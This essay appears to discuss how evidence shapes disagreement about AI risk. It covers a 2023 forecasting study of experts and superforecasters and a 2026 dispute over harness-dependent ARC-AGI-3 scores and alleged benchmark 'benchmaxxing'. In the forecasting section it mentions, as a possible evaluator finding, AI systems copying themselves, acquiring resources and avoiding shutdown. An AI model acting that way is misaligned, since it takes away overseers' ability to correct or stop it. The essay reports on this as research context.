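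In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The institute tried to find out what evidence would bring their views closer together.

"Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk" brought together two groups who disagreed about the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, made up of specialists, put it at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They read each other's arguments and discussed them at length, but their estimates hardly changed.

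The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

A figure like this weights how much each answer would change people's minds by how likely that answer is. A finding that would shift someone's forecast by ten points, but has a one in ten chance of happening, contributes about one point. If that finding did come, it could therefore matter much more to people than 5% suggests.

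The journalist Dylan Matthews inferred that a lack of information can't explain the disagreement, because if it did, so much new information and argument would have had a bigger effect. That is plausible, but the participants mostly exchanged arguments rather than new test results. People may also be less willing to change their minds in response to an opponent than in response to a measurement. In the survey attached to the biology trial, a real result lowered the median forecast slightly.

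The study had only 22 participants, who weren't a random sample of either side, so it is weak evidence of how people in general respond to evidence. It does suggest why trust in the tester may not be enough, since a person can fully believe an evaluator's report that AI can copy itself and still expect people to keep it under control. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the peer-reviewed version, presents the project as an exploration of the limits of this kind of collaboration.

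### One model, one tester and two scores

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's best scores on ARC-AGI-3 were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features, though the two scores came from different reasoning settings. At the "high" setting, the gap was wider, with scores of 54.8% and 99.9%. ARC Prize ran both tests, so the comparison comes close to an experiment in which the source stays the same. Nobody could attribute the difference to a hostile tester, so people had to argue about which score should count.

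When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March, it barred special harnesses from its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who had built software around it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University that supports this rule. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

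OpenAI's complaint in July began much as Collins would have predicted, with the company suspecting the test because it didn't believe the result. Its researchers were puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, since the model had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game. But they then looked for a specific fault in the harness, fixed it and measured the difference, as Franklin would have asked.

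François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allowed general settings that any customer could use. He saw "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

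The distinction makes sense given the Duke test, in which the hand-made harness failed on an unfamiliar game. OpenAI's memory features worked on non-public games they hadn't been built for, so the features can't have contained the solutions. They also made the test cheaper, with the 99.9% run costing about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000.

That doesn't make 99.9% the true score. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, where a model has to decide for itself which notes to keep. OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings its customers use. People who play the games don't lose their train of thought after every move, which favours OpenAI's view. The dispute over whether models should have had tools for Apple's puzzles was similar. Running the test again wouldn't settle either dispute.

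A harness can also change how companies' models compare. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the Duke test shows why it needs checking on games the builders had never seen. If the result holds up on those games, most of the apparent gap between Opus 5 and Astra would come from the harness.

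Suspicion of motives did play a part, but mainly toward OpenAI's announcement. TNW reports that Fortune found OpenAI had changed five figures after publishing them. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, used the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies should say what they changed.

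ARC Prize has possible conflicts of interest too, since it accepts donations from AI laboratories. It states in its testing policy that donors have no influence over the tests, and that staff with an interest in a laboratory take no part in decisions about it. An outside panel that includes Melanie Mitchell reviews its methods. ARC Prize also publishes replays of the games, so a reader who doesn't trust these rules can see what the model did.

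By September, ARC Prize and OpenAI agreed on both numbers, and ARC Prize now reports results from the two harnesses separately. They agreed less on what the numbers meant. Mike Knoop, ARC Prize's other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. ARC Prize had already said at the launch in March, when every model scored below 1%, that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't adopt this standard to exclude Astra.
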